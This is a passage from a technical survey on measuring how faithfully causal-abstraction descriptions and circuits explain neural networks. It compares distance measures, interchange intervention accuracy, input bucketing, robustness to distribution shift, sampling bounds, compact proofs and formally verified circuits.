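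$$\mathrm{error} = \max_{S,\,x} \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}\big(P_{\mathcal{H}}(\cdot \mid do(S{=}x)),\ P^{\tau}_{\mathcal{L}}(\cdot \mid do(S{=}x))\big)}.$$

To get $P^{\tau}_{\mathcal{L}}$, we pick a low-level version of "set $S$ to $x$" at random from a stated distribution, run the low-level model, and translate the result into high-level terms.

Rischel and Weichwald chose the Jensen–Shannon distance because, as they prove, the combined error of several simplification steps never exceeds the sum of the errors of each step. The KL divergence lacks this property. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first step removes the influence of one machine, and the second removes the influence of the other. With both machines at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model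 gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest value, and the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, which appears to be a mistake for 0.01.) With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors of the two steps are 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, use the same distance, $D_{JS}$, but take the worst low-level intervention instead of mixing them:

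$$e(\tau) = \max_{X,Y}\ \max_{i}\ D_{JS}\big(\tau_Y(P_{\mathcal{L}}(N_Y \mid i)),\ P_{\mathcal{H}}(Y \mid \omega(i))\big).$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are separate sets of high-level variables, $i$ ranges over interventions on the low-level variables aligned with $X$, and $N_Y$ is the part aligned with $Y$. If we intervene only on the equality circuit's stored answers, again carrying out "different" at random, the error is 1 under this formula but about 0.005 under Rischel and Weichwald's.

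Zennaro and colleagues illustrate the measure with smoking and cancer. In the low-level model, 12% of people get cancer if we stop them smoking and 62% if we make them smoke. A high-level model that gives 20% and 70% has an error of 0.077. Both figures are eight points too high, but the 0.077 comes from the non-smokers. The gap for smokers gives only about 0.060, because the same eight points count for less closer to 50%. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, generalize the measure to any distance, and to passive observations as well as interventions.

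Researchers who use the Jensen–Shannon distance don't have to decide how far apart two outcomes are. Rischel and Weichwald count this as an advantage, arguing that it is odd to rate the importance of high-level variables we have only just invented. But it also means that the distance treats outcomes as unrelated labels. If the true temperature is always 70, a model that always predicts 71 gets the same score as one that always predicts 0. This is fine when the answer is True or False, but usually not when it is a sum.

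### Top answer, log odds or divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers also have to decide how to compare outputs. They commonly check whether the most likely answer matches, measure how much the log odds between two chosen answers differ, or compute the divergence between the full output distributions.

We can see how they differ in the equality network by reading $y$ as the log odds of False over True. An output of 0 then gives each answer a probability of one half, and we still count a tie as True. The last column is the KL divergence from a high-level model that is certain of the right answer, using natural logarithms.

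| $(d_1, d_2)$ | Right answer | Log odds $y$ | Network's answer | Probability of right answer | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 0) | False | 2 | False | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| (1, 0) | False | 0.01 | False | 0.5025 | 0.688 |
| (100, 100) | True | 0 | True | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| (200, 1) | True | 0.01 | False | 0.4975 | 0.698 |

Scoring by top answer catches the mistake in the last row, but it doesn't show that every correct True is a tie, which the slightest disturbance could overturn. It also misses effects too small to change an answer. For example, the MLP direction in GPT-2 weakened the preference for the right name but rarely reversed it.

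The mistake is a shift of 0.01 in log odds, which would be too small to notice in any average that includes values like 2. Log odds measure partial effects well, but they cover only the two answers we chose. If an intervention makes a third word the most likely, the log odds between the first two can stay exactly as predicted.

Divergence takes every possible answer into account and changes smoothly, which makes it convenient for training. *CAuSE* (2025), for example, minimises the KL divergence between two networks' outputs after matching swaps. In the table, though, the wrong answer scores only 0.005 worse than a right one. Divergence can also be large when the answers agree. In the ten cases where the later-year circuit diverged most from the full model, both still had the same most likely answer. Most of those sentences started in a late year such as 94, which leaves only a few possible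 endings, while the replacement activations came from a year such as 01, which allows almost any. The divergence was large because the circuit spread its probability over more numbers.

When a task has one right answer, it makes sense to report top-answer accuracy alongside one of the two graded scores. Top-answer accuracy is much less informative when many answers are acceptable.

### What goes into the average

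The choice of inputs and interventions can change the score as much as the choice of distance. If the differences in the equality network only go up to 199, the circuit is perfect, because no ratio exceeds 199. The score also depends on how we carry out "set the first answer to different". The circuit fails on 1 in 201 inputs if we always write in a difference of 200, but never fails if we always write in 5, because the other difference would have to be above 995 to cause a failure.

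Earlier work on these circuits had paired inputs that differed only in their names, so the replacement activations came from a sentence with the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined every input with every replacement, which also changes the place and the object. This test is harder, and it partly tests a different claim, because a circuit for choosing between two names might reasonably leave out the parts that keep track of the object, as long as the claim includes the condition that those parts keep their usual values.

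Many measures also omit interventions on the parts of the network that the description ignores. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations are known. For each system, they also made the explanation wrong by changing either it or the system, and checked whether each measure detected the mismatch. Only measures that used interventions, including interventions on low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, reliably distinguished valid explanations from incorrect ones.

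Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, does both. It draws a high-level intervention $\nu$, a low-level version $\mu$ of it and background conditions $u$, and combines the resulting distances:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \underset{\nu,\ \mu,\ u}{\mathrm{Agg}}\ D\big(\mathcal{H}(Y \mid \tau_U(u), do(\nu)),\ \tau_Y(\mathcal{L}(N_Y \mid u, do(\mu)))\big).$$

Some of the sampled interventions change the ignored variables, to check that these have no influence. The measure passed every test on all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions.

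When we intervene on parts of a neural network that the description ignores, we should test only the parts that are supposed to be irrelevant. A layer that only passes on a variable's effect is not irrelevant, even if the description leaves it out. For example, the second hidden layer of the equality network has no counterpart in the circuit, but overwriting it changes the answer because it carries the two stored answers to the output. A test that counted this change as an error would reject a correct description.

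### When the conditions change

All the averages above are reliable for future inputs only if those inputs resemble the test inputs. If the differences in the equality network range from 0 up to 1,000 instead of up to 200, the circuit fails on 4,030 of 1,002,001 combinations. That is only 0.4%, but about 80 times the earlier rate, even though neither the network nor the circuit has changed.

One response is to take the worst case over conditions and the average over everything else. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, do this for models with random background conditions. They estimate the distribution of those conditions from data, $\hat\rho$, and consider every distribution $\rho$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. They then look for the translation $T$ with the smallest error under the least favourable one:

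$$\min_{T}\ \sup_{\rho\,\in\,B_\varepsilon(\hat\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\big[e_T(\rho, i)\big].$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is an ordinary average under fixed conditions. As $\varepsilon$ grows, it approaches a requirement that the description hold under all conditions.

The distance between distributions is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance we can move probability to turn one distribution into the other. On the equality network, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 lets us move one ten-thousandth of the probability by one unit. If we keep the inputs to whole numbers and move that probability from neighbouring combinations onto (200, 1) and (1, 200), the error roughly triples. A tiny shift can therefore matter when failures are rare, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is far too small to cover the change from 200 to 1,000.

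On two simulated systems with linear mechanisms, a non-robust method did slightly better than the robust one when conditions stayed the same, but much worse as more of the data shifted. The robust method's largest gain was on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to map pixels to 64 higher-level variables. With fully corrupted test data, the average error was about 22,200 for the non-robust version and 471 for the best competing method. The robust method's error was 215 with the theoretically recommended $\varepsilon$, and 48 with the value that turned out to work best. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 268 against 320, with a spread of around 140 on each, so the difference is weak evidence.

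Felekis and colleagues allow only linear translations and assume that the researcher already knows which interventions correspond. None of their experiments involves a language model. Their idea of stating in advance how much the conditions may change would still be useful for language models, because an IIA is usually reported without such a statement.

### Simpler but less accurate

The equality circuit is wrong on two combinations. The network answers False exactly when one difference is more than 199 times the other, and this description is never wrong. It covers the ordinary cases, since any positive number is more than 199 times zero. It also holds when we set $(h_1, h_2)$ to (5, 5), a state that has no meaning in the equality circuit. However, this description needs two stored variables that hold sizes, with 201 possible values each, instead of only "same" or "different".

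Many people would still reasonably prefer the equality circuit as an explanation, because it shows why the network succeeds at its task, which the ratio rule leaves obscure. It is also more stable. The threshold of 199 depends on an arbitrary weight, and changing that weight from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the threshold to 1,999 but leaves the equality circuit unchanged. Scientists often use descriptions like this. Beckers and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, which is wrong about real gases but extremely useful, and they note that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases.

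The comparison with gases is imperfect. Rischel and Weichwald observe that a simplified model can be closer to reality than the detailed model it came from, because both are approximations. That can't happen here because the low-level model is the network itself, so every disagreement is an error in the high-level description.

Beckers and colleagues prove that whenever each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, we can rewrite the low-level mechanisms so that the high-level model fits exactly, however bad that model is. So the fact that a circuit exactly describes some idealised network is no evidence for the circuit as a description of the real one. To judge the circuit, we have to measure how far the real network is from the idealised one.

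A high-level model can also be too simple. Zennaro and colleagues note that a model with a single state has an abstraction error of zero, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong. They add a penalty for lost information, the distance between the original distribution and one rebuilt from the high-level model. This doesn't quite solve the problem in their own example, where the single-state model still gets a better total than a model that gets every effect of smoking on cancer right. The single-state model has an information loss of 0.37, while the more useful model has a loss of 0.44 because its proportion of smokers is wrong. Correcting that proportion lowers its loss to 0.24.

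Rischel and Weichwald suggest judging a model by how well it does its job when we know what that job is, and by its resemblance to the original only when we don't. By that standard, the equality circuit is better for a student who wants to know how the network solves the task, and the ratio rule is better for an engineer who has to guarantee the network's answers. The engineer could also keep the equality circuit but restrict it to inputs where at least one difference is zero or neither is more than 199 times the other. The circuit is exact on those inputs, and the description is still short. An average error of 2 in 40,401 doesn't reveal this restriction, because a single score for all inputs doesn't show where a description fails. Li, Tan and colleagues make this point about IIA in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026).

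## Finding the inputs on which the description holds

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78 can mean that the description is slightly wrong everywhere, so that any swap has about a one in five chance of failing. It can also mean that the description is exactly right on most inputs and wrong on the others. In the second case, anyone who can tell the two sets of inputs apart can rely on the description on the inputs where it holds.

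### Linking inputs that can trade places

Li and colleagues use a graph to tell the two situations apart. Each point is an input that the network answers correctly. Two inputs are linked if copying the aligned state from either one into the other gives the answer the high-level model predicts. If a description is exact on some set of inputs, every pair in that set is linked.

Suppose instead that the failures were scattered at random, with each swap among 1,000 inputs succeeding independently with probability 0.78. Two inputs would then be linked with probability $0.78^2 \approx 0.61$, and the largest group with every pair linked would contain only about 20 inputs. A group of several hundred is therefore strong evidence that the failures have a pattern.

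Finding the largest fully linked group is computationally hard, and a single failed swap can split an otherwise linked group. Li and colleagues therefore accept any group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, stopping before that share falls below 98%. The largest group found becomes the first "bucket". The search can then run again on the remaining inputs, and any left at the end form their own bucket.

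The last step is to train a classifier that predicts an input's bucket from its features. Researchers can label these features by hand or extract them from the network's activations with a sparse autoencoder. The classifier tests whether the buckets follow a real boundary or arose by chance in the sample. It also saves work, because checking every pair among 512 inputs takes about 260,000 swaps.

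### One branch of a formula

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to judge sequences of six symbols by the formula

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Here $o_1$ says that the third and fifth symbols differ, $o_2$ that the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ that the second and fourth match. Write $o_4$ for $o_1 \wedge o_2$. The model was right 99.7% of the time.

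The researchers deliberately started with a description whose only variable was the final answer, $o_5$. As expected, DAS aligned it almost perfectly with the last position in the prompt. It also found a partial match at an earlier position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. $o_4$ was False in the main bucket for this earlier site and True in the other. When $o_4$ is False, the formula reduces to $o_5 = o_3$, so a site that holds only $o_3$ looks as if it holds the answer.

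We can check that this explains the score. Suppose the site holds exactly $o_3$, and that $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each True half the time. After a swap from source $s$ into base $b$, the network computes $o_4(b) \vee o_3(s)$, while the description predicts $o_4(s) \vee o_3(s)$. These always agree when $o_3(s)$ is True. When it is False, they agree only if $o_4$ is the same on both inputs, which has probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 5/8$. The expected IIA is therefore

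$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac58 = \tfrac{13}{16} \approx 0.81,$$

which is close to the measured 0.78. The same reasoning gives the scores within each bucket:

| Inputs | Share of all inputs | IIA of a site that holds $o_3$ | IIA of swapping nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| $o_4$ is False | 75% | 1 | 0.5 |
| $o_4$ is True | 25% | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues treat the alignment as faithful within both buckets, but only the larger one provides evidence. In the smaller bucket, $o_4$ is True, so the answer is True whatever $o_3$ is. Swaps within that bucket should not change the answer, so even a site that held no information would score 1.

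The split suggested that the description was missing $o_4$, so the researchers added it and repeated the procedure. DAS located $o_4$ almost perfectly at a later position in layer 7 and found another partial match in layer 5. In the main bucket for the layer 5 site, $o_1$ was always False, which suggested that $o_1$ was the next missing variable. This bucket is weak evidence by itself, because $o_4$ is False whenever $o_1$ is, so here too the swaps should change nothing. A direct search gave stronger evidence, placing $o_1$ at the layer 5 site and $o_3$ at the site where the procedure began.

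The result is a complete description in which $o_1$ and $o_2$ give $o_4$, and $o_4$ and $o_3$ give the answer. Li and colleagues say that their method recovers this description "from scratch", but that slightly overstates the result, because they had written the formula themselves and could easily recognise what the inputs in a bucket had in common. On a task whose parts nobody has named, someone would have to work that out by looking at the inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate description to start from.

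### Positions and languages

The next test used Gemma-2 2B, a pretrained model, which read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who filled a particular container. According to the description under test, the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. Earlier work had found that this description fits the model well for statements near the beginning and end of the list but poorly for those in the middle.

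The graph showed the same pattern without anyone inspecting each position. Only 24% of all pairs were linked, and most questions in the main bucket were about the first three statements or the last one. On new prompts, a rule that admitted only questions about those four positions gave an IIA of 90%, with 81% of pairs linked. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached an IIA of 98%, with 97% of pairs linked. This suggests that Gemma's activations carry information about whether the description will hold on a given prompt. But a classifier can raise its IIA by admitting fewer inputs, so reports of IIA should include the share of inputs admitted.

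The swaps in this bucket are a real test, because copying the state from a question about the first statement into one about the last should change the name. The third experiment is less informative. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city but not other facts about the city, such as its continent and time zone. The best one had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The search found a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder where almost no swaps worked.

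Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. Even this conclusion may be too strong. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would pass and produce the same two buckets. A classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy, but it only needed to identify from Llama's activations which language people speak in a city.

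### Different descriptions for different inputs

Inputs outside the main bucket still need a description. Pîslar and colleagues combine several simple high-level models and assign each input to one of them. On each input, only the assigned model's variables are active, and the others are empty.

Pîslar and colleagues' GPT-2 model that adds three numbers shows why this might be necessary. DAS could find $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, every description with a partial sum was partly right. The best was the one with $x+y$, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and has no access to $z$ when it processes $y$. They infer that a layer in the middle holds different quantities for different inputs.

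To build a combined model, they tested each candidate on every pair of the 1,000 possible inputs. They then set a minimum IIA, found the largest group of inputs on which some candidate reached it, assigned that group to that candidate, and repeated the search on the rest. Inputs that fitted no candidate went to the trivial model, which stores only the total and so says nothing about how the network computes it. If $\Delta_{\text{trivial}}$ is the set of those inputs, the strength of the combined model is

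$$1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}.$$

Strength and faithfulness trade off. We can make any description perfectly faithful by assigning every input on which it fails to the trivial model, but the description then explains fewer inputs. In layer 7 of the adding network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

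The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". One natural method works from the inside outwards, and another first moves the outer "not" inwards. In one comparison at layer 10, each single model was perfectly faithful on at most half of the inputs, while a combination of them covered 75%. Another combination, with one variable from each method, covered 88%.

Part of this gain is automatic. An ideal search never covers fewer inputs when it has more models to choose from. Dividing the inputs also removes tests, because the score counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. Two equal groups exclude half of all possible swaps, and ten equal groups exclude nine tenths. The combined model doesn't predict what happens when we copy a state from one group into another, because the variable it would need is empty on the source input. A useful baseline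 would be the number of inputs the same search covers after we shuffle the failed swaps at random.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

All these experiments test for boundaries within one kind of input. A description is more useful if it also helps with inputs unlike those used to find it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested for this on Llama-3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located variables on familiar prompts and used them to predict which altered prompts the model would get wrong.

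Their main method, counterfactual simulation, copies the state of a variable from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model computed the variable in the usual way, the copied state should produce the predicted answer in all of them. If it often fails to, the model is probably not using its usual mechanism, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong.

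The table compares this with the model's confidence in its own answer and with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
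|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price brackets, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

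Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. On familiar prompts its advantage was much smaller, and on the price task the probe beat it, 0.955 to 0.907. Many features of a network's state predict mistakes on familiar inputs, but few still do after the inputs change, and those are mostly the features the model uses to produce its answer.

The descriptions did not hold on many of the new prompts because the usual mechanism failed, and that failure made the prediction possible. The method checks whether a description holds on each input, much as Li and colleagues' classifier does, but on inputs of a new kind.

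Huang and colleagues found that alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted the model's mistakes better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes those variables correctly even when its final answer is wrong. When two alignments have similar IIAs, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts better.

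### What a general claim has to state

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to say exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions it covers and which rival explanations the evidence can't separate. A claim about new inputs also needs an argument that the effect will carry over. Statisticians call this transportability and have worked out conditions under which an effect measured in one population holds in another. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests on the tested prompts, that alone doesn't show the change will work against a new jailbreak.

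Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods establish, and a common pattern was generalising from a single set of inputs. They judged the strength of a claim mainly by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure measures loose wording, not how many findings are false.

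They are too strict in holding that an intervention alone can't show what a model would have done on a particular prompt had some activation been different. We can run a deterministic network again on the same prompt with only that activation changed, and the result answers the question for that prompt. Their view is right for a patient, because nobody can treat a patient twice under identical conditions. For a network, the difficulty they describe arises when we apply the result to other prompts, as when Gemma's answer labels changed from letters to digits.

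### Cutting the scope until the description is true

An obvious objection is that we can make any description true if we may drop the inputs on which it fails. In the extreme case, each input gets its own bucket. The only swap left replaces an input's state with itself, so every description that gives the right outputs scores 1.

Comparing each bucket's score with the score for swapping nothing exposes this trick. It also exposes the English-speaking cities and the inputs with $o_4$ True, where the buckets are large but the swaps never require the network to change its answer. The comparison can still miss a bad description, because someone could search a large graph for a few dozen inputs on which that description happens to make correct, non-trivial predictions.

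A selection like that should fail on new inputs if the researcher has to state the boundary before testing them. Anyone can apply a rule such as "the question is about one of the first three statements or the last" to a prompt the researchers never saw, which isn't possible with a list of the prompts that passed. The rule also has to be short compared with the number of inputs it classifies, or it becomes a list in another form. The share of inputs it covers has to appear next to the IIA, so that readers can see how much the researchers excluded to get that score.

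A boundary can hold on new inputs of the same kind and still be described in the wrong terms. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, if the child who compared shapes and faces had failed with arrows, we should conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within some limited domain, and that the original test had not tested the general ability. The rule for Gemma can be tested in the same way. In a list of ten statements, the last statement is also the tenth, so a list of twenty would show whether the rule should say "the last" or "the tenth".

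## Putting a bound on the error

An IIA of 0.90 measures accuracy on the swaps that researchers ran, while a bound also applies to swaps they didn't run. How much we can conclude about those swaps depends on whether the bound comes from a random sample, separate checks on each stage of the network, or a proof.

### What a sample can guarantee

Suppose we fix an alignment, draw 1,000 independent pairs of base and source, and measure IIA on them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 differs from the true average by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

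$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} \approx 0.043 \quad\text{for } n = 1{,}000.$$

A measured IIA of 0.90 therefore puts the true average between about 0.857 and 0.943, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

We can say more if all 1,000 swaps succeed. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. So we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

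Both figures assume that we chose the alignment before seeing these pairs. If we try 100 combinations of layer, position and training run on the same 1,000 pairs and report the best, the margin has to cover all 100 and grows to 0.064. We can avoid this increase by testing the chosen alignment on fresh pairs.

The pairs must also be independent, which they aren't if we reuse inputs. For example, 32 inputs form 992 ordered pairs. If 2% of all inputs are unusual, and a swap fails exactly when it involves an unusual input, the true failure rate is about 4%. But a random sample of 32 inputs has a 52% chance of containing no unusual ones, in which case all 992 swaps succeed. If we then treated the pairs as independent, we would conclude that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%.

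Hoeffding also gave a bound for averages over all pairs. Its effective sample size is the number of pairs we can form without using any input twice, which is 16 here, so the margin is 0.34. For the roughly 260,000 swaps among 512 inputs, the guaranteed margin is 0.085, compared with 0.003 if the swaps were independent. The real uncertainty is often smaller than the guaranteed margin, but running more swaps among the same inputs can't eliminate that uncertainty.

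Neither figure bounds the worst-case error. The equality network's failure rate of 2 in 40,401 is well below 0.3%, but its worst-case error is 1.

Neither figure carries over to a new distribution. Raising the largest difference from 200 to 1,000 brings the same network's failure rate to 0.4%, which is above the bound from the old sample. To transfer a bound, we have to assume a limit on how far the inputs can change. For instance, if no input becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most $c$. That assumption doesn't cover a difference of 700, which the old distribution never produced. Felekis and colleagues consider sets of distributions that do allow new inputs, as long as little probability moves far.

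### When each stage is nearly right

Checking a description one stage at a time is often easier than checking it all at once, but small errors in each stage don't guarantee a small error at the end.

Let $f_l$ be stage $l$ of the network and $g_l$ the description of that stage, written in the same coordinates. Suppose the network enters the stage in state $x$ and the description in state $x'$, at most $e_{l-1}$ apart. Then

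$$\|f_l(x) - g_l(x')\| \le \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\| + \|f_l(x') - g_l(x')\| \le K_l\, e_{l-1} + \varepsilon_l.$$

Here $K_l$ is the stage's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two states, and $\varepsilon_l$ is the error of the stage's own description. The new distance $e_l$ is at most the right-hand side, so we can apply the same step to the next stage. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this recursion to bound the error of a whole network's description.

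Suppose there are ten stages, each with an error of 0.01, and each can double a deviation. The bound after ten stages is

$$0.01\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^9) = 0.01 \times 1{,}023 = 10.23.$$

If a difference of 1 is enough to change the answer, this bound is useless, even though every stage looked almost perfect. Half of the bound comes from the first stage, whose error doubles nine times. If the stages never amplified errors, the bound would be 0.10, and if they halved them, it would stay below 0.02.

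By contrast, Rischel and Weichwald's additive rule limits the combined error of ten simplifications, each with an error of 0.01, to 0.10. The rule requires that no later step increase the distance between two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance meets this requirement because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. A distance that depends on how far apart values are, such as the Wasserstein distance, can increase. In their counterexample, a map doubles the Wasserstein distance by taking two points that are 1 apart to two points that are 2 apart. For such distances, the additive rule holds only if we exclude maps like this one, that is, if every $K_l$ is at most 1.

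The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids amplification, but it ignores the size of a difference, so a state of 0.51 where the description gives 0.50 counts as the largest possible error. The theorem also uses the worst case over all interventions, and we can't substitute an average from sampled swaps.

If high-level values are either right or wrong, we can use a simpler rule and add the stages' error rates. If each of ten stages computes a wrong value on at most 1% of the network's runs, then at least 90% of the runs contain no mistake. This holds only if we test each stage on the states that the network itself passes to it, and the 90% applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the tested ones.

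### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input without running the network on each one if it uses knowledge of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP, and average accuracy was 99.92%.

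The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number n as to n − 1, and it copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the last number's direct path to the output, which bypasses the head.

There are about 16.8 million possible input sequences. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof pairs each sequence with a few simpler ones that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. Checking only the simpler sequences, and assuming the least favourable order, takes about four million times fewer operations.

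Still shorter proofs rely on more of the description. Some treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number and then bound the error of that approximation. These are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every triple of numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
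| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a generic error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The averaging trick shows how a proof can fail to account for accuracy that the model has. Suppose one part of the model contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. If a proof minimizes each part separately to save time, it gets 0 for the first and −10 for the second, as if $y$ could be 0 and 10 at once. The trick moves the average of the second part, for each value of $y$, into the first before taking the minimum, which restores the correct total here.

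The proof assumes that anything the description leaves unexplained takes the most damaging values possible, an approach Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing instead uses values from random inputs, which estimates the typical damage but doesn't bound the worst case. Because the proof's calculation uses the model's real weights, a wrong description can weaken the bound but can't push it above the model's true accuracy.

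We can therefore use these proofs to compare descriptions. Among proofs of the same length, a more faithful description should give a higher bound. Gross and colleagues found this pattern among their models. The bound was tighter when the attention scores were closer to the approximation, although in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The bound alone is no evidence for a description, since running the network on every input gives the best bound without using one. The proofs also bound only accuracy on the task, not how far the network and the algorithm disagree under interventions.

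Even with one layer, worst-case bounds on small errors compound. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and this product can be approximated very well because its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. A proof takes less computation if it approximates each matrix separately and never computes the full product. The leftover errors are small, but the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes it too loose to guarantee useful accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

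Later work obtained useful bounds for small networks that do modular addition and other group operations, again with proofs written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to replace this manual work with a crosscoder, which describes all of a network's layers with a single set of sparse features. On language models with tens of millions of parameters, the bound is informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model, and the proof for attention layers is unfinished.

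Much of the crosscoder's error arises when several features act on the same neuron. In the main test model, the largest feature supplied 30% of a neuron's input on average. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, so training may be able to produce descriptions that are easier to use in proofs.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. They run the two side by side on the same input and use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, to check that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount. Their search starts with the whole network and deletes a component only if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network.

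They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on small image classifiers. The sizes count neurons for MNIST and filters for the others:

| Task | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
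| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search rejects any circuit that doesn't hold throughout the region, so all the verified circuits necessarily do. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits fail and that fixing this takes only a few more components.

The method can also account for the choice of ablation, which moved a circuit's accuracy from 0% to 100% in the equality network. Hadad and colleagues require agreement for every set of values that the deleted parts can take across a region of inputs, so the researcher chooses a region instead of a single replacement value. Depending on the task, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by replacing deleted parts with zeros met this requirement, as did 33% to 63% of those found by replacing them with averages.

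Even a verified search can stop too early if it deletes one component at a time. Suppose a circuit takes the "exclusive or" of three components, one that outputs $x_2$ and two that output $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Deleting either copy alone breaks the circuit, but deleting both leaves it correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't get stuck like this when adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and they give conditions on the regions that guarantee this property.

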